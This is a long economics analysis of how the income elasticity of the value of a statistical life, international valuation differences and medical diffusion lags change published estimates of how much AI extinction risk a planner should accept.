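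Surveys from many countries give similar results. The meta-analysis behind the OECD's 2012 guidance produced income elasticities of 0.7 to 0.9, or 0.3 to 0.4 for studies that met stricter quality standards. Masterman and Viscusi (2018), in *The Income Elasticity of Global Values of a Statistical Life*, found an elasticity of about 1 overall, or 0.65 to 0.80 after allowing for other differences between studies. Their estimate was about 0.55 for more affluent countries and 1.0 for poorer ones.

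The OECD's 2025 review has the most data. Its chapter on income, *Potential VSL adjustment factors*, uses 3,870 estimates from 276 studies. The simplest model gives an income elasticity of 1.11, with a confidence interval from 0.67 to 1.55. Adding controls for the type of study lowers it to 1.02, and comparing countries within the same year raises it to 1.14. Elasticities for rich countries alone range from −0.6 to 1.5, and those for low- and middle-income countries range from 1.2 to 2.1.

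Evidence from poorer countries is limited. Robinson, Hammitt and O’Keeffe (2019), in *Valuing Mortality Risk Reductions in Global Benefit-Cost Analysis*, searched for studies in 172 countries and found 26 that met their criteria. These came from only 15 countries, none of which is now classified as low-income. For each local VSL, they calculated the income elasticity that would produce it from the American VSL. The elasticities averaged 1.5 and ranged from 1.1 to 2.6.

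That range is weaker evidence for an elasticity above 1 than it appears, because the method partly guarantees that result. Robinson and colleagues dropped results in which the VSL was an implausibly large multiple of average income, using the American multiple of about 160 as their guide. Any poorer country with a smaller multiple than America's must have an implied elasticity above 1. The researchers also dropped multiples below 20, and the two limits together removed 12 of the 27 estimates. They had reasons for both limits, and they say that the remaining studies show no clear relationship between income and the VSL.

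### Growth over time

An AI boom would make whole societies richer over time, so the most relevant studies follow one population as its income grows, but there are few of them. In *Changes in the Value of Life, 1940-1980*, Costa and Kahn estimated the American VSL every ten years over a period when fatal accident rates fell sharply. They found an income elasticity of 1.5 to 1.7. Using that elasticity, they calculate that the latest small gains in longevity are worth more than the large gains of the early 20th century.

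Hammitt, Liu and Liu compared wages and workplace deaths in Taiwan for each year from 1982 to 1997. The estimated VSL rose fivefold while household earnings rose by 60% and the rate of workplace deaths halved. Attributing the whole rise to income gives an elasticity of between two and five.

But workers choose their jobs, so the VSL researchers infer from a worker's wage depends partly on which job the worker took. Hammitt and colleagues corrected for this by estimating a VSL for each worker in each year and relating it to household income and personal characteristics. The elasticity dropped to between 0.65 and 0.91. Costa and Kahn's estimate could have the same problem, and no one has corrected it in this way.

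Repeated surveys also give different elasticities. Two surveys in Chengdu, China, in 2005 and 2016 imply an elasticity of 3.0, while two identical Czech surveys five years apart imply 0.77. When the OECD used only changes within countries, it got 1.6 (its text gives 1.4), with a confidence interval from −1.5 to 4.8, which includes every value of γ proposed for AI models.

There are good reasons for these comparisons to differ. Neighbours with different incomes share hospitals, safety laws and attitudes to danger, while countries differ in all of these. As a country develops, its people may care more about safety for reasons other than income, and an estimate based on growth would attribute that change to income. The elasticity may also fall as people get richer. Hammitt and Robinson describe a study of American workers in which it was 2.2 near the bottom of the wage distribution and 1.2 near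 the top. They argue that very poor people need most of their money for food and shelter, so they can spare little for small reductions in risk.

Jones's formula also makes the elasticity higher at low incomes, because v is smaller there. With γ = 2, the elasticity becomes much too high. A life-year in a country with a sixth of American consumption would be worth 216 times less than in America, which is an elasticity of 3 between the two countries. Below a seventh of American consumption, or about $5,700 a year on Jones's figures, a life-year would have a negative value. For the country with a sixth of American consumption, γ would have to be about 1.24 to match the average elasticity of 1.5 that Robinson and colleagues found (own calculation).

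### Lashkari's objection

In his slides on Jones's work, Lashkari uses the formula to infer the curvature of utility from measured elasticities. Subtracting 1/v from elasticities of 0.5 to 1 gives a curvature of about 0.3 to 0.8. Jones prefers curvatures above 1 and bases his cautious conclusions on values of 2 and 3.

Lashkari's range is somewhat too low. Costa and Kahn, one of the four works he cites for it, estimates an elasticity of 1.5 to 1.7, which is above his range and implies a curvature of 1.3 to 1.5. The OECD's newer estimates of 1.0 to 1.1 imply a curvature of 0.83 to 0.93, and the confidence interval around its simplest result runs from 0.5 to 1.4. A higher value of life also raises the curvature slightly. With v at 11, roughly what the US health department's life-year value implies, an elasticity of 1.1 gives a curvature of 1.01 (own calculation).

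On this evidence, curvature is near 1. If it is 1 or lower, Jones's planner would accept any risk short of certain extinction in return for unlimited consumption.

The table shows his cutoff model at different elasticities, with v kept at 6 and his other assumptions unchanged. The last row is his result for γ = 2, and the other rows are this report's calculations. "Any" means any risk short of certainty.

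| Elasticity today | Curvature (γ) | 10% growth, same mortality | 10% growth, half the mortality | Unlimited consumption, same mortality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.33 | any | any | any |
| 1.0 | 0.83 | 80% | any | any |
| 1.1 | 0.93 | 48% | 71% | any |
| 1.5 | 1.33 | 14% | 37% | 25% |
| 2.2 | 2 | 4.9% | 29.0% | 7.1% |

Using the OECD's elasticity instead of Jones's multiplies the cutoff for growth alone by about ten. At an elasticity of 0.5, even 10% growth justifies any risk. The growth continues forever, and the benefits of later years grow faster than discounting shrinks them, so the total benefit is infinite and outweighs any finite loss.

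The results are equally strange for the machine that people can switch off, which carries a 1% yearly risk of extinction. At an elasticity of 1.1, Jones's planner runs it for 88 years instead of four and a half, with a 59% chance that everyone dies. If the elasticity is below about 1.07, v never reaches the stopping point of 10 and the planner never turns the machine off, even though this makes eventual extinction certain (own calculation). The measured elasticities fall on both sides of 1.07.

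### Does other evidence support higher curvature?

One reply to Lashkari is that economists have estimated curvature in other ways and got higher numbers. In standard theory, γ also describes how much people dislike taking risks with money. Kaplow notes in *The Value of a Statistical Life and the Coefficient of Relative Risk* that estimates of this dislike, especially those from financial markets, are above 1 and often much higher. Hammitt, Liu and Liu cite estimates that start at around 1, with many above 5.

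Kaplow concludes that the evidence is inconsistent, which he calls an anomaly. High aversion to financial risk should go with an equally high income elasticity of the VSL, but he reports measured elasticities of 0.5 to 0.6, which are hard to reconcile even with a γ below 1. If the financial evidence were decisive and γ were 5, doubling people's incomes should raise the value of their lives more than thirtyfold. Among the VSL estimates, only the top of the uncorrected range for Taiwan comes close to that. Theory could explain some of the mismatch, since the elasticity can be lower than risk aversion if people can change how much they work.

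Health spending gives more direct support for high curvature. Americans have devoted a growing share of their resources to health over half a century, and Hall and Jones argue in *The Value of Life and the Rise in Health Spending* that this is a rational response to rising incomes. As people grow richer, a third car adds little, but extra years to enjoy their wealth remain valuable. The preferences economists commonly use to explain saving, asset prices and work imply an income elasticity of health spending well above 1.

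This is stronger evidence for an elasticity above 1 than for the specific value of 2.2. Health spending could also have grown because more treatments became available, or because insured patients didn't see what their care cost.

### One number with several jobs

The conflict may arise because Jones's formula uses γ for three things, and a single number might not fit them all. γ describes how much people dislike risks to their income and how reluctant they are to have less in one year and more in another. It also sets how fast the value of life rises with income.

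Cordoba and Ripoll (2017), in *Risk Aversion and the Value of Life*, use preferences that separate attitudes to risk from attitudes to timing. They show that values of life can remain plausible even when people are very reluctant to shift consumption between years. In such a model, the value of life can rise in proportion to income (an elasticity of 1) even when evidence from saving points to high curvature in utility.

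This weakens Lashkari's inference, since a low elasticity of the VSL no longer proves that curvature is low for every purpose. But it weakens the defence of Jones's γ = 2 at least as much, because the bet on AI trades a chance of survival for higher consumption, the same trade that the VSL measures. In Jones's framework, when v is 6, a 1% rise in consumption makes a year of life one-sixth of 1% better. If economists knew v at every level of consumption, they could add up these steps to work out how much better a rich life is than an ordinary one, without evidence from saving or financial markets. A tenfold rise in consumption would make each year 47% better if v stayed at 6, but only 15% better with γ = 2, which implies that v rises to 69 (own calculation).

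### Beyond any income yet measured

The most convincing reply is that nobody has measured v at the incomes in question. An economy growing at 10% a year for 40 years would make people 55 times richer. The OECD's *Recommended VSL estimates for policy analysis* uses an elasticity of 1 by default, but warns that extrapolation is especially uncertain for very rich and very poor countries. The uncertainty is already large for Luxembourg, where the estimated VSL is $19.2 million at an elasticity of 1 and $12.1 million at 0.5. The OECD says that the literature offers little guidance on which figure is too high, and that economists know less about the elasticity over time than about the elasticity between countries.

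The OECD suggests comparing what people would pay with what they have. Today a VSL of $10 million means paying $1,000 to remove a 1-in-10,000 risk of death, or 2.5% of Jones's $40,000 of annual consumption. If consumption were 55 times as large and the elasticity were 1, the share would still be 2.5%. With γ = 2, the VSL at that consumption would be about $35 billion, and people would pay $3.5 million to remove the same risk, which is more than a year and a half of their consumption (own calculation). Such a payment is far outside anything in the data, though people with very little left to buy might make it.

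The measured income elasticity of the value of life seems, if anything, to be lower among richer people. If that trend continued as incomes grew, Jones's planner would be even more willing to accept risk from AI. But the trend may not last, because people whose material wants are nearly satisfied could start to value safety much more, and no current study could detect that.

Jones chooses γ above 1 because he dislikes the idea of accepting any risk, however large, for infinite consumption. Avoiding that result requires only that the benefit of a year have some upper limit, however high. The following three values of γ all avoid it. With γ = 2, the best possible year is 17% better than an ordinary American year now. With γ = 1.33, it is 50% better, and with γ = 1.1, it is 167% better (own calculation).

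The disagreement matters much less when the gain is modest. Suppose people must choose between today's consumption forever and a single permanent increase, with nothing else changing. The highest extinction risk worth taking is then (own calculation):

| Elasticity today | Consumption doubles | Ten times | 100 times | Unlimited |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 13% | 48% | 84% | any |
| 1.0 | 11% | 32% | 54% | any |
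| 1.5 | 9% | 21% | 28% | 33% |
| 2.2 | 8% | 13% | 14% | 14% |

The cutoff for a doubling of consumption is around 10% whichever elasticity is right. The cutoffs diverge only as consumption moves beyond the range economists have studied, so claims about how much risk people should accept for a hundredfold rise depend mostly on the shape of the formula.

### Which conclusions depend on the elasticity

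Jones's most cautious results depend on an income elasticity of about 2 or more. These results are the cutoffs of 2% to 5% for faster growth alone and 3% to 7% for unlimited consumption, and the advice to switch a dangerous machine off within a few years. Some estimates are that high, but they come mostly from uncorrected studies of growth over time, from poorer countries or from low-paid workers, and most estimates are much closer to 1. At the more defensible elasticity of 1.5, the cutoff for growth alone is 14%, which is still far from reckless.

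His advice never to start a machine with a 2% yearly risk is more robust. It follows from the present value of life and holds at any elasticity above about 0.97. Below that, v falls so much as people get richer that running the machine forever is better than never starting it (own calculation).

Longer life can justify a large extinction risk even without high curvature. In Jones's model, halving mortality while consumption stays constant justifies a 25% risk at any elasticity, and if incomes also grow, lower curvature raises that cutoff. Bostrom's launch rule doesn't include money, so the elasticity affects it only if wealth makes each year better. Someone who rejects the gamble on longer life therefore has to dispute the number of added years, their timing or quality, or the treatment of extinction.

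Trammell and Aschenbrenner expect richer societies to give up a larger share of their consumption to reduce extinction risk. This also depends on the elasticity, because it requires v to rise. In Jones's example, people should spend a little under 2% of their income on AI safety. If they became ten times richer while the danger stayed the same, they should spend about 17% with γ = 2, still a little under 2% with an elasticity of 1, and less than 1% with an elasticity of 0.5 (own calculation).

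## How US and global valuations change the conclusions

The income elasticity of the value of a statistical life (VSL) also determines how much a life is worth in one country compared with another. Jones's models use American incomes and values of life. But extinction caused by AI would kill about 8 billion people. Only one in 24 of them is American, and most of the others have much less to spend on safety. Replacing American values with local ones leaves some results unchanged and multiplies others several times over.

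### Applying an American value abroad

Many poor countries have no VSL studies of their own. Economists fill the gap with benefit transfer, which estimates one country's VSL from another's by adjusting for income:

VSL_B = VSL_US × (Y_B ÷ Y_US)^ε

Here Y is income per person, B is the other country and ε is the income elasticity. Suppose the American VSL is $10 million. Average income worldwide is roughly a quarter of the American level after adjusting for prices. For a low-income country, Jones gives a usable ratio, since he puts American living standards at around 50 times those of the least developed nations. The formula then gives these values (own calculation):

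| Elasticity (ε) | World average (1/4 of US income) | Low-income country (1/50 of US income) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | $3.8 million | $647,000 |
| 1 | $2.5 million | $200,000 |
| 1.5 | $1.25 million | $28,000 |

The choice of elasticity changes the world figure threefold and the low-income figure 23-fold, so it matters most where economists have the least evidence.

The $28,000 value of a life is probably too low. On Jones's figures, someone with a fiftieth of American consumption lives on $800 a year. Spread over 40 years, $28,000 comes to about $700 a year, so a year of life would be worth less than what the person consumes in that year. Jones cites the economist Sherwin Rosen's argument that people should be willing to give up at least their consumption to live, since they would lose it anyway if they died. An elasticity of 1.5 may describe the difference between America and middle-income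 countries, but it can't hold for the poorest countries.

### What $620 trillion a year means

*Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* cites 170,000 deaths a day, or 62 million a year. At $10 million each, a year's deaths are valued at $620 trillion. If world output per person is a quarter of the American figure of $86,000, the world produces about $170 trillion a year, and the value placed on the deaths is 3.6 times that (own calculation).

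People could not pay the $620 trillion. The average person's risk of dying this year is about 0.8%, and removing it would be worth $77,500 at the American price. That is nearly two years of consumption for an American and nearly eight for someone on $10,000 a year, and they would have to pay it every year. That figure is therefore neither an amount people could spend nor an estimate of what AI could add to the economy.

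The same method gives more sensible answers for small changes. A medical advance that prevented 1% of the world's deaths would be worth $6.2 trillion a year at the American value and $1.55 trillion at the world-average value of $2.5 million. The lower figure is 0.9% of world output, which people could afford.

A planner could also compare the total value of one year's deaths with the cost of extinction. At $10 million per life, 8 billion lives are worth $80,000 trillion, and one year's deaths are 0.8% of that. A planner who counted every death equally would therefore accept an extinction risk of up to 0.8% to prevent one year's deaths. At $2.5 million per life, both totals fall to a quarter, so the maximum acceptable risk is still 0.8% (own calculation).

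### When the gains and losses are both lives

The price cancels here for the same reason as in Bostrom's launch rule, but only if every life has the same price. If the price varies with income, the result depends on whose lives AI would lengthen.

Suppose a fifth of the world's people have a VSL of $10 million and the rest have a VSL of $1 million. Everyone has 40 years left, and a successful launch would add 20 years for some or all of them. The highest extinction risk worth taking is then (own calculation):

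| Who gains 20 years | One value for everyone | Each group's own value |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 33% | 33% |
| Only the rich fifth | 9% | 26% |
| Only the other four-fifths | 29% | 13% |

With local values, the planner would accept almost three times as much risk for a benefit that reached only the rich, even though the other four-fifths of humanity would face the same danger and gain nothing.

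### When people stake their lives for higher incomes

The value placed on a life matters much more when people risk their lives for money. Jones argues that rich and poor people would disagree about taking that risk. He expects people in the poorest countries, and low-income Americans, to be more willing to take it for much higher living standards. *At What Point Do We Decide AI's Risks Outweigh Its Promise?* (Gilson, 2024) reports his explanation that extra money does less good for people who are already rich.

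His cutoff model shows how large the disagreement could be. With γ = 2 and American consumption set to 1, the benefit of a year of life is 7 − 1/c. For an American this is 6. For someone with a quarter of American consumption it is 7 − 4, or 3. Welfare per person is now 7 ÷ r − 4 ÷ (r + g), which gives:

- Without AI: 7 ÷ 0.02 − 4 ÷ 0.04 = 350 − 100 = 250.
- With AI and 10% growth: 7 ÷ 0.02 − 4 ÷ 0.12 = 350 − 33.3 = 316.7.
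- With AI, 10% growth and half the mortality: 7 ÷ 0.015 − 4 ÷ 0.115 = 466.7 − 34.8 = 431.9.

The cutoff for growth alone is 1 − 250 ÷ 316.7, or about 21%, compared with 4.9% for Americans. If AI also lengthens lives, it is about 42%, compared with 29%. If AI halved mortality but left growth at 2%, the cutoffs would be 29% and 26% (own calculation), so almost all of the difference comes from the value of growth.

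It also appears in Jones's example of a machine that raises consumption by 10% a year and carries a 2% yearly risk of extinction. Americans should never switch the machine on. People with a quarter of American consumption should run it for 12 years if γ = 2, at a total extinction risk of 22%, or for just under four years if γ = 1, at a total risk of 7% (own calculation).

The diminishing value of extra money explains only part of this. Growth of 10% brings $4,000 to an American who consumes $40,000 a year but only $1,000 to someone who consumes $10,000. With γ = 1, the two gains do equal good, and the poorer person accepts more risk only because the formula gives their life a lower value, 4.6 instead of 6. With γ = 2, the poorer person's $1,000 does about four times as much good as the American's $4,000, but the formula also treats a year of the poorer person's life as half as good as a year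 of the American's.

### Where the American formula breaks down

That low rating is hard to believe. With γ = 2, a year of life at a quarter of American consumption is worth only 0.75 years of consumption, which is below Rosen's minimum of 1. With γ = 3, the benefit of such a year is 6.5 − 1 ÷ (2 × 0.25²) = 6.5 − 8, or −1.5. Since Jones counts death as zero, the formula gives the life of a person with average world consumption a lower value than death. The value is negative for anyone who consumes less than 28% of the American level, or about $11,100 a year, which includes most of humanity (own calculation).

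This problem is easy to miss in the cutoffs. With γ = 3, the cutoffs for such a person still look plausible, at 34% for growth alone and 52% with half the mortality, because ordinary growth in the model makes their life worth living within about five years. At a fiftieth of American consumption, welfare without AI is negative even with γ = 2, at −900, so extinction would count as an improvement (own calculation). These results come from extending a curve fitted at one income level to incomes far below it, so they are not evidence of how poor people value their lives.

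A better approach is to start from a value of life suited to the population in question. *Population and Welfare* (Adhami, Bils and colleagues, 2025) measures how much population growth has added to human welfare compared with growth in consumption per person. To put the two in the same units, it multiplies population growth by a value-of-life factor, which averages nearly 3 across countries since 1960. On that figure, 1% more people is worth about as much as 3% more consumption for each person. The factor plays the same role as Jones's v, which is 6.

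Benefit transfer with an elasticity of 1.5 happens to give the same value, v = 3. At a quarter of American income, the VSL falls to an eighth and consumption to a quarter, so v halves from 6 to 3. The table shows Jones's cutoffs for someone with a quarter of American consumption, using different values of v and keeping γ = 2 for the benefits of later growth (own calculation).

| How v is set | v | 10% growth, same mortality | 10% growth, half the mortality |
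|---|---|---|---|
| Benefit transfer, elasticity 0.7 | 9.1 | 3.4% | 27.8% |
| Benefit transfer, elasticity 1 | 6 | 4.9% | 29.0% |
| Benefit transfer, elasticity 1.5 | 3 | 8.7% | 32.2% |
| Jones's American formula | 0.75 | 21.1% | 42.1% |

Jones's formula implies an elasticity of 2.5 between the two income levels, which is higher than most estimates. With an elasticity of 1, poorer people have the same cutoffs as Americans, and below 1 they should be more cautious. The range of 0.5 to 1 that Lashkari takes from the literature would therefore reverse Jones's conclusion or, at 1, remove the difference.

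Resetting v for each country creates a different problem, because it assumes that people's preferences depend on where they live. If people with a quarter of American consumption have v = 3 and γ = 2, their v will rise to 15 by the time they are as rich as Americans are today, but Americans' v is 6. A single curve that gives v = 6 at American consumption and v = 3 at a quarter of it needs a γ of about 1.26. With that curve, the cutoffs are 26% for growth alone and 47% with longer lives at a quarter of American consumption, and 17% and 39% at American consumption (own calculation).

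Poorer people still accept more risk on this curve, so Jones's observation still holds if the elasticity is well above 1. But the gap for growth alone shrinks from 16 percentage points to 10, and the American cutoff more than triples. Evidence from poorer countries therefore matters even to a planner who cares only about Americans, because it helps show how steeply the value of life rises with income.

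### When safety spending is a share of income

In his 2025 paper, Jones sets spending on AI safety by the rule s ÷ (1 − s) = η × δ × V, where V, the value of remaining life in years of consumption, is about 180 for the United States. If people everywhere consume the same share of their income, benefit transfer gives another country

V_B = 180 × (Y_B ÷ Y_US)^(ε − 1).

With an elasticity of 1, the exponent is zero and V is 180 in every country. A country with a quarter of American income has a quarter of the VSL and a quarter of the consumption, so their ratio doesn't change. In Jones's example, where the risk is 1% and spending reduces it slightly, both countries should spend a little under 2% of their income, or about $1,500 per person in the United States and $380 in the poorer country.

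For a country with a quarter of American income, an elasticity of 1.5 halves V to 90 and lowers the share to 0.9%. An elasticity of 0.7 raises V to 273 and the share to 2.7% (own calculation). In Jones's full model, a V of 90 is equivalent to valuing an American life at $5 million, which roughly halves the best amount to spend.

Spending on asteroid defence fits an elasticity of about 1. In *Existential AI risk*, a discussion of Jones's paper, Chevalier (2025) notes that GDP per person and VSL estimates in Europe are both about half the American level. She estimates that the European Union also spends about half as much per person on asteroid defence, which is about the same share of income. This is only one comparison between two rich economies, and both spend far less than their VSLs would justify.

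Spending an equal share of income is right for every country only if a full year of each country's GDP would remove the same amount of risk, which is how Jones measures effectiveness. A small, poor country could spend 2% of its income on its own safety research and barely reduce the risk. The calculation makes more sense for a planner who can pool the world's money.

### Whose values to use

Standard cost-benefit analysis adds up what each person would pay for their own safety, which respects people's choices about their own lives. At the American VSL, removing a 1-in-10,000 risk of death is worth $1,000. A government that taxed someone living on $800 a year that much for the added safety would leave them unable to eat. At their own VSL of about $200,000 (assuming an elasticity of 1), the same reduction is worth $20, which is a much better guide to what they want.

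Adding these amounts across countries is a problem because it counts one American life as much as 50 lives in the low-income country. The difference comes from how much people can afford to pay, and a poor person may want to live just as much as a rich one.

Using one value for everyone avoids this. American agencies already do so domestically. The Environmental Protection Agency, for example, applies the same VSL to rich and poor Americans. Doing so worldwide is harder because no single value suits everyone who might have to pay. Under the American value, people in poor countries would have to buy more safety than they can afford, while the world average of $2.5 million would leave Americans without protection they would gladly pay for.

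Income weights offer a way to treat lives equally without ignoring what people can afford. They count each dollar according to how much good it does for the person who gains or loses it. With γ = 1, a dollar counts four times as much for someone with a quarter of American consumption, and 50 times as much for someone with a fiftieth. If the elasticity of the VSL is also 1, the weighted value of a life is $10 million in all three places:

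- United States: $10 million × 1 = $10 million.
- World average: $2.5 million × 4 = $10 million.
- Low-income country: $200,000 × 50 = $10 million.

The weights also apply to costs. Taking $1,000 from someone who lives on $10,000 counts as a loss of $4,000, so a safety programme looks better if richer people pay for it.

Weighted values are equal across incomes only if the elasticity (ε) equals the curvature (γ). The weighted VSL is $10 million × (Y_B ÷ Y_US)^(ε − γ). With ε = 1 and γ = 2, a life at a quarter of American income counts as $40 million, four times as much as an American life. In Jones's formula, the elasticity is always higher than γ, so poorer lives count for less. With γ = 2, a life at a quarter of American consumption has a weighted value of $5 million, because the formula rates each year at that consumption as half as good as a year at the American level (own calculation).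 Income weights therefore don't guarantee that lives count equally, and someone who believes they should has to state that assumption directly.

Some moral views give extra weight to benefits for people who are worse off. *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* argues that people who are poor, sick or old should, other things equal, want an earlier launch than people who are content and secure, so giving them priority brings the best launch date forward. The argument holds only if the benefits reach these people while they are alive.

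A single value for everyone's life is easier to defend than each person's willingness to pay when deciding how much extinction risk to accept, because everyone would lose the same thing and nobody buys protection from extinction separately. Willingness to pay is more useful for deciding how much each country should contribute to safety, because it avoids charging poor people amounts based on American incomes.

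### Charities that save lives for $5,000

A common objection to spending $10 million per life on AI safety is that charities can save lives far more cheaply. Charities recommended by the evaluator GiveWell save lives in poor countries for about $5,000 per life, or 2,000 times less.

The $5,000 is the cost of saving a life, while the $10 million VSL reflects how much people value their own safety. A family's smoke detector is worth buying even if the same money would do more good abroad, and a child's life isn't less valuable because the vaccine that protects it is cheap. The comparison therefore doesn't show that the VSL is too high, or that Americans would be wrong to buy protection for themselves at $1 million per life saved.

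Passing a cost-benefit test in the United States doesn't make a programme the best use of money for someone who values all lives equally. Such a person should compare the cost per life saved of each option, including AI safety and malaria nets. How AI safety compares depends on how much risk it removes. A $10 billion safety programme would match the charities if it lowered the chance of extinction by 1 in 4,000, since that would save 2 million of 8 billion lives on average (own calculation). Nobody knows whether such a programme could achieve that, whereas evidence from past programmes supports the charities' figures.

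Only a limited number of lives can also be saved at $5,000 each. Gilson reports Jones's view that the United States should spend at least $310 billion a year on AI safety. At $5,000 per life, that money would save 62 million lives a year, as many as die worldwide from all causes. Most of those deaths are from diseases that no charity can prevent for $5,000, so the cost per life would rise long before all the money was spent. The comparison is a good reason to fund the cheapest life-saving work first, but a weaker reason not to fund AI safety as well.

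### A planner for one country and a planner for the world

National governments usually make these decisions, and preventing a global catastrophe can be worthwhile even if a government counts only the benefits to its own citizens. In *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, Shulman and Thornley estimate that a package of measures against nuclear war, engineered pandemics and AI disasters would cost the United States less than $400 billion over a decade and cut the chance of a catastrophe that kills at least 5 billion people by at least 0.1 percentage points.

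Such a catastrophe would kill at least five-ninths of a world population of 9 billion. If Americans faced the same risk as everyone else, the package would save 181,500 American lives on average. Shulman and Thornley value each life at $7 million, the bottom of the Transportation Department's range at the time, for a total of $1.27 trillion. They then assume the benefit arrives only after ten years and discount it at 7% a year, which leaves $646 billion, still well above the cost. About 80% of the life-years saved would go to Americans already alive.

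The calculation uses deliberately cautious monetary assumptions, but the 0.1-point risk reduction is a judgement, and the package passes the cost-benefit test only if the true reduction is at least 0.06 points (own calculation). Shulman and Thornley think 0.5 points is a better estimate. They also allow at most $10 billion of the total for AI safety and governance, so their result supports a broad programme more than it supports the very large AI budgets in Jones's paper.

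Counting lives worldwide justifies more expensive measures. Shulman and Thornley consider a $1 trillion measure that would also cut the risk by 0.1 percentage points. On their cautious figures, it costs too much for the United States alone but would be worth funding for a group of countries that shared the cost. Counting only American lives, the measure is justified if each life is valued at $10.8 million or more, and the health department's current value of $14.1 million is above that threshold. A world planner would be saving 5 million lives and could justify the measure at any value above about $390,000 per life (own calculation). That is well below the world-average VSL in every row of the benefit-transfer table, so the decision to count foreigners matters much more here than the value assigned to their lives.

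Counting lives worldwide also closes much of the gap with the charities. The $400 billion package costs $2.2 million per American life saved but $80,000 per life saved worldwide, or $16,000 with Shulman and Thornley's preferred estimate of the risk reduction (own calculation).

Governments do sometimes count people abroad, as the Biden administration did when it included harm to foreigners in its estimate of the damage from carbon emissions. Chevalier uses asteroids to test how much governments pay to prevent a global disaster. She assumes that American planetary defence since 2015 has halved the annual risk of an asteroid devastating the United States, from about 2.4 in a million. Spending a generously estimated $3 billion on this over ten years implies a value of around $0.75 million per American life, a tenth of the $7.5 million that Jones's model would suggest.

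Indifference to foreigners can't explain a figure that low, because the calculation counts only Americans. If it included everyone the largest asteroids might kill, the implied value would be about $50,000 per life (own calculation). Chevalier suggests that people may see extinction as less bad than the sum of individual deaths, or may struggle to judge very small risks. Her estimate of the risk reduction is, as she says, a rough guess, but the spending is still evidence that a government's VSL for road safety doesn't predict what it will spend to prevent extinction, even when the public approves. In a 2023 Pew survey, only 9% of American adults thought NASA should not work on asteroid defence.

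Countries outside the United States and Europe spend almost nothing on asteroid defence, and Chevalier expects the same problem with AI. Safety research by one country protects everyone, so others can leave that country to pay for it. If rich countries instead slow their AI development, poorer countries with more to gain from growth might speed up theirs and cancel some of the benefit. This second danger depends partly on the elasticity. If it is 1 or lower, people in poorer countries have no more reason than Americans to accept the risk, though their governments may still be tempted by gains that they don't have to share.

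Rich countries may also be tempted to accept global risks for their own gain. Suppose AI brought 10% growth to the United States alone but put everyone at risk. With γ = 2, an American planner who ignored the 23 of every 24 people who live elsewhere would accept a 4.9% chance of extinction. A planner who weighted everyone's wellbeing equally, and assumed that people elsewhere consumed a quarter as much as Americans, would accept only about 0.3% (own calculation).

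Companies may have an even narrower view. Gilson reports Jones's concern that AI entrepreneurs may tolerate more risk than the average person. In the later interview with Gilson, Jones describes the race between AI labs as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each lab keeps going because it expects the others to continue even if it stops. He suggests taxing AI chips to pay for safety research, and controlling advanced AI through international agreements, as with nuclear weapons. Such an agreement would need the consent of countries with very different incomes, and a risk limit based on US valuations might seem too strict to some and too loose to others.

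## How long AI's medical advances take to spread, and who benefits

An AI launch that ended in extinction would kill people in every country at about the same time, but the medical benefits of a successful launch would reach them at different times, because someone has to test new treatments, manufacture them, pay for them and get them to patients. Bostrom's launch rule omits these delays and assumes that everyone's mortality hazard falls on launch day, in Malawi as well as in the United States.

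*Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* accounts for slow trials and rollout of medicine from weaker AI, but not of the treatments that superintelligence would invent.

### What a delay does to the cutoff

Suppose treatments reach a person L years after the launch, and until then the person faces the ordinary hazard m₀. The chance of living long enough to benefit is e^(−m₀L). Discounting reduces the value of the benefit by a further e^(−ρL). The share of the original gain that remains is therefore

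e^(−(ρ + m₀)L).

At a 3% discount rate, the 40 years people already have count as 18.2 years and the 1,400 years after a successful launch count as 32.6, a gain of 14.4 discounted years. A ten-year lag reduces the gain to 8.3 years, or 58% of its original size. A successful launch is then worth 18.2 + 8.3 = 26.5 years, and the cutoff falls from 44% to 31% (1 − 18.2 ÷ 26.5). A 20-year lag leaves a third of the gain and lowers the cutoff to 21%. The table gives the cutoffs for other lags (own calculation).

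| Lag | 1,400 years, no discounting | 60 years, no discounting | 1,400 years, 3% | 60 years, 3% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 97% | 33% | 44% | 15% |
| 5 years | 97% | 31% | 38% | 12% |
| 10 years | 96% | 28% | 31% | 9% |
| 20 years | 95% | 23% | 21% | 6% |
| 50 years | 91% | 13% | 5% | 1% |

Without discounting, even a 50-year lag hardly changes the cutoff if treatments make lives very long. Most people would die waiting, but the survivors would gain so many years that the average gain stays high. The lag matters much more if people discount the future or if the treatments add only a few decades.

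In the timing model, slow diffusion is a reason to launch later, even though an earlier launch would start the spread of treatments sooner. Slow diffusion reduces the benefit to people alive now, so the benefit justifies less risk. With a 3% discount rate and a starting risk of 50% that falls by 10% a year, the best delay is 11.3 years if treatments reach everyone at once, 14.6 years with a 10-year lag, and 18.5 years with a 20-year lag (own calculation).

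Unequal lags can also give people conflicting interests. Suppose a fifth of the world gets the treatments at launch and everyone else gets them 20 years later. At a 3% discount rate, the highest extinction risk at which a launch is worthwhile is 44% for the first group, 21% for the second and 27% for the world as a whole (own calculation). A launch with a 35% risk of extinction would therefore be worthwhile for the people served first but not for everyone else.

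### How long new medicines have taken

The best recent data on medicines come from *Low- and middle-income countries experienced delays accessing new essential medicines, 1982–2024* (Wouters and Kuha, 2024), which tracks when 119 medicines on the World Health Organization's essential list went on sale in 75 markets. After a medicine first went on sale anywhere, usually in the United States or western Europe, the median wait was 2.7 years in high-income countries and 8.0 years in low-income ones. The gap between richer and poorer countries hardly changed over four decades.

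These waits start only after a medicine has passed its trials. *Development, launch, and scale-up of health products in low-income and middle-income countries* (Mao, Urli Hodges and colleagues, 2025) cites a review that found an average of 10.5 years between the first human trials and approval in the United States, a delay that patients in rich countries face too. The table shows how each delay changes Bostrom's cutoff for a 1,400-year life at a 3% discount rate, assuming that people everywhere have 40 years left (own calculation).

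| Country income group | Median wait after first sale | Cutoff with that wait | Cutoff with 10.5 years of trials added |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | 2.7 years | 41% | 28% |
| Upper-middle | 4.5 years | 38% | 26% |
| Lower-middle | 6.9 years | 35% | 23% |
| Low | 8.0 years | 34% | 22% |

Trials lower the cutoff more than the difference between rich and poor countries does. But a treatment still has to reach patients after it goes on sale, and that probably takes longer where incomes are low.

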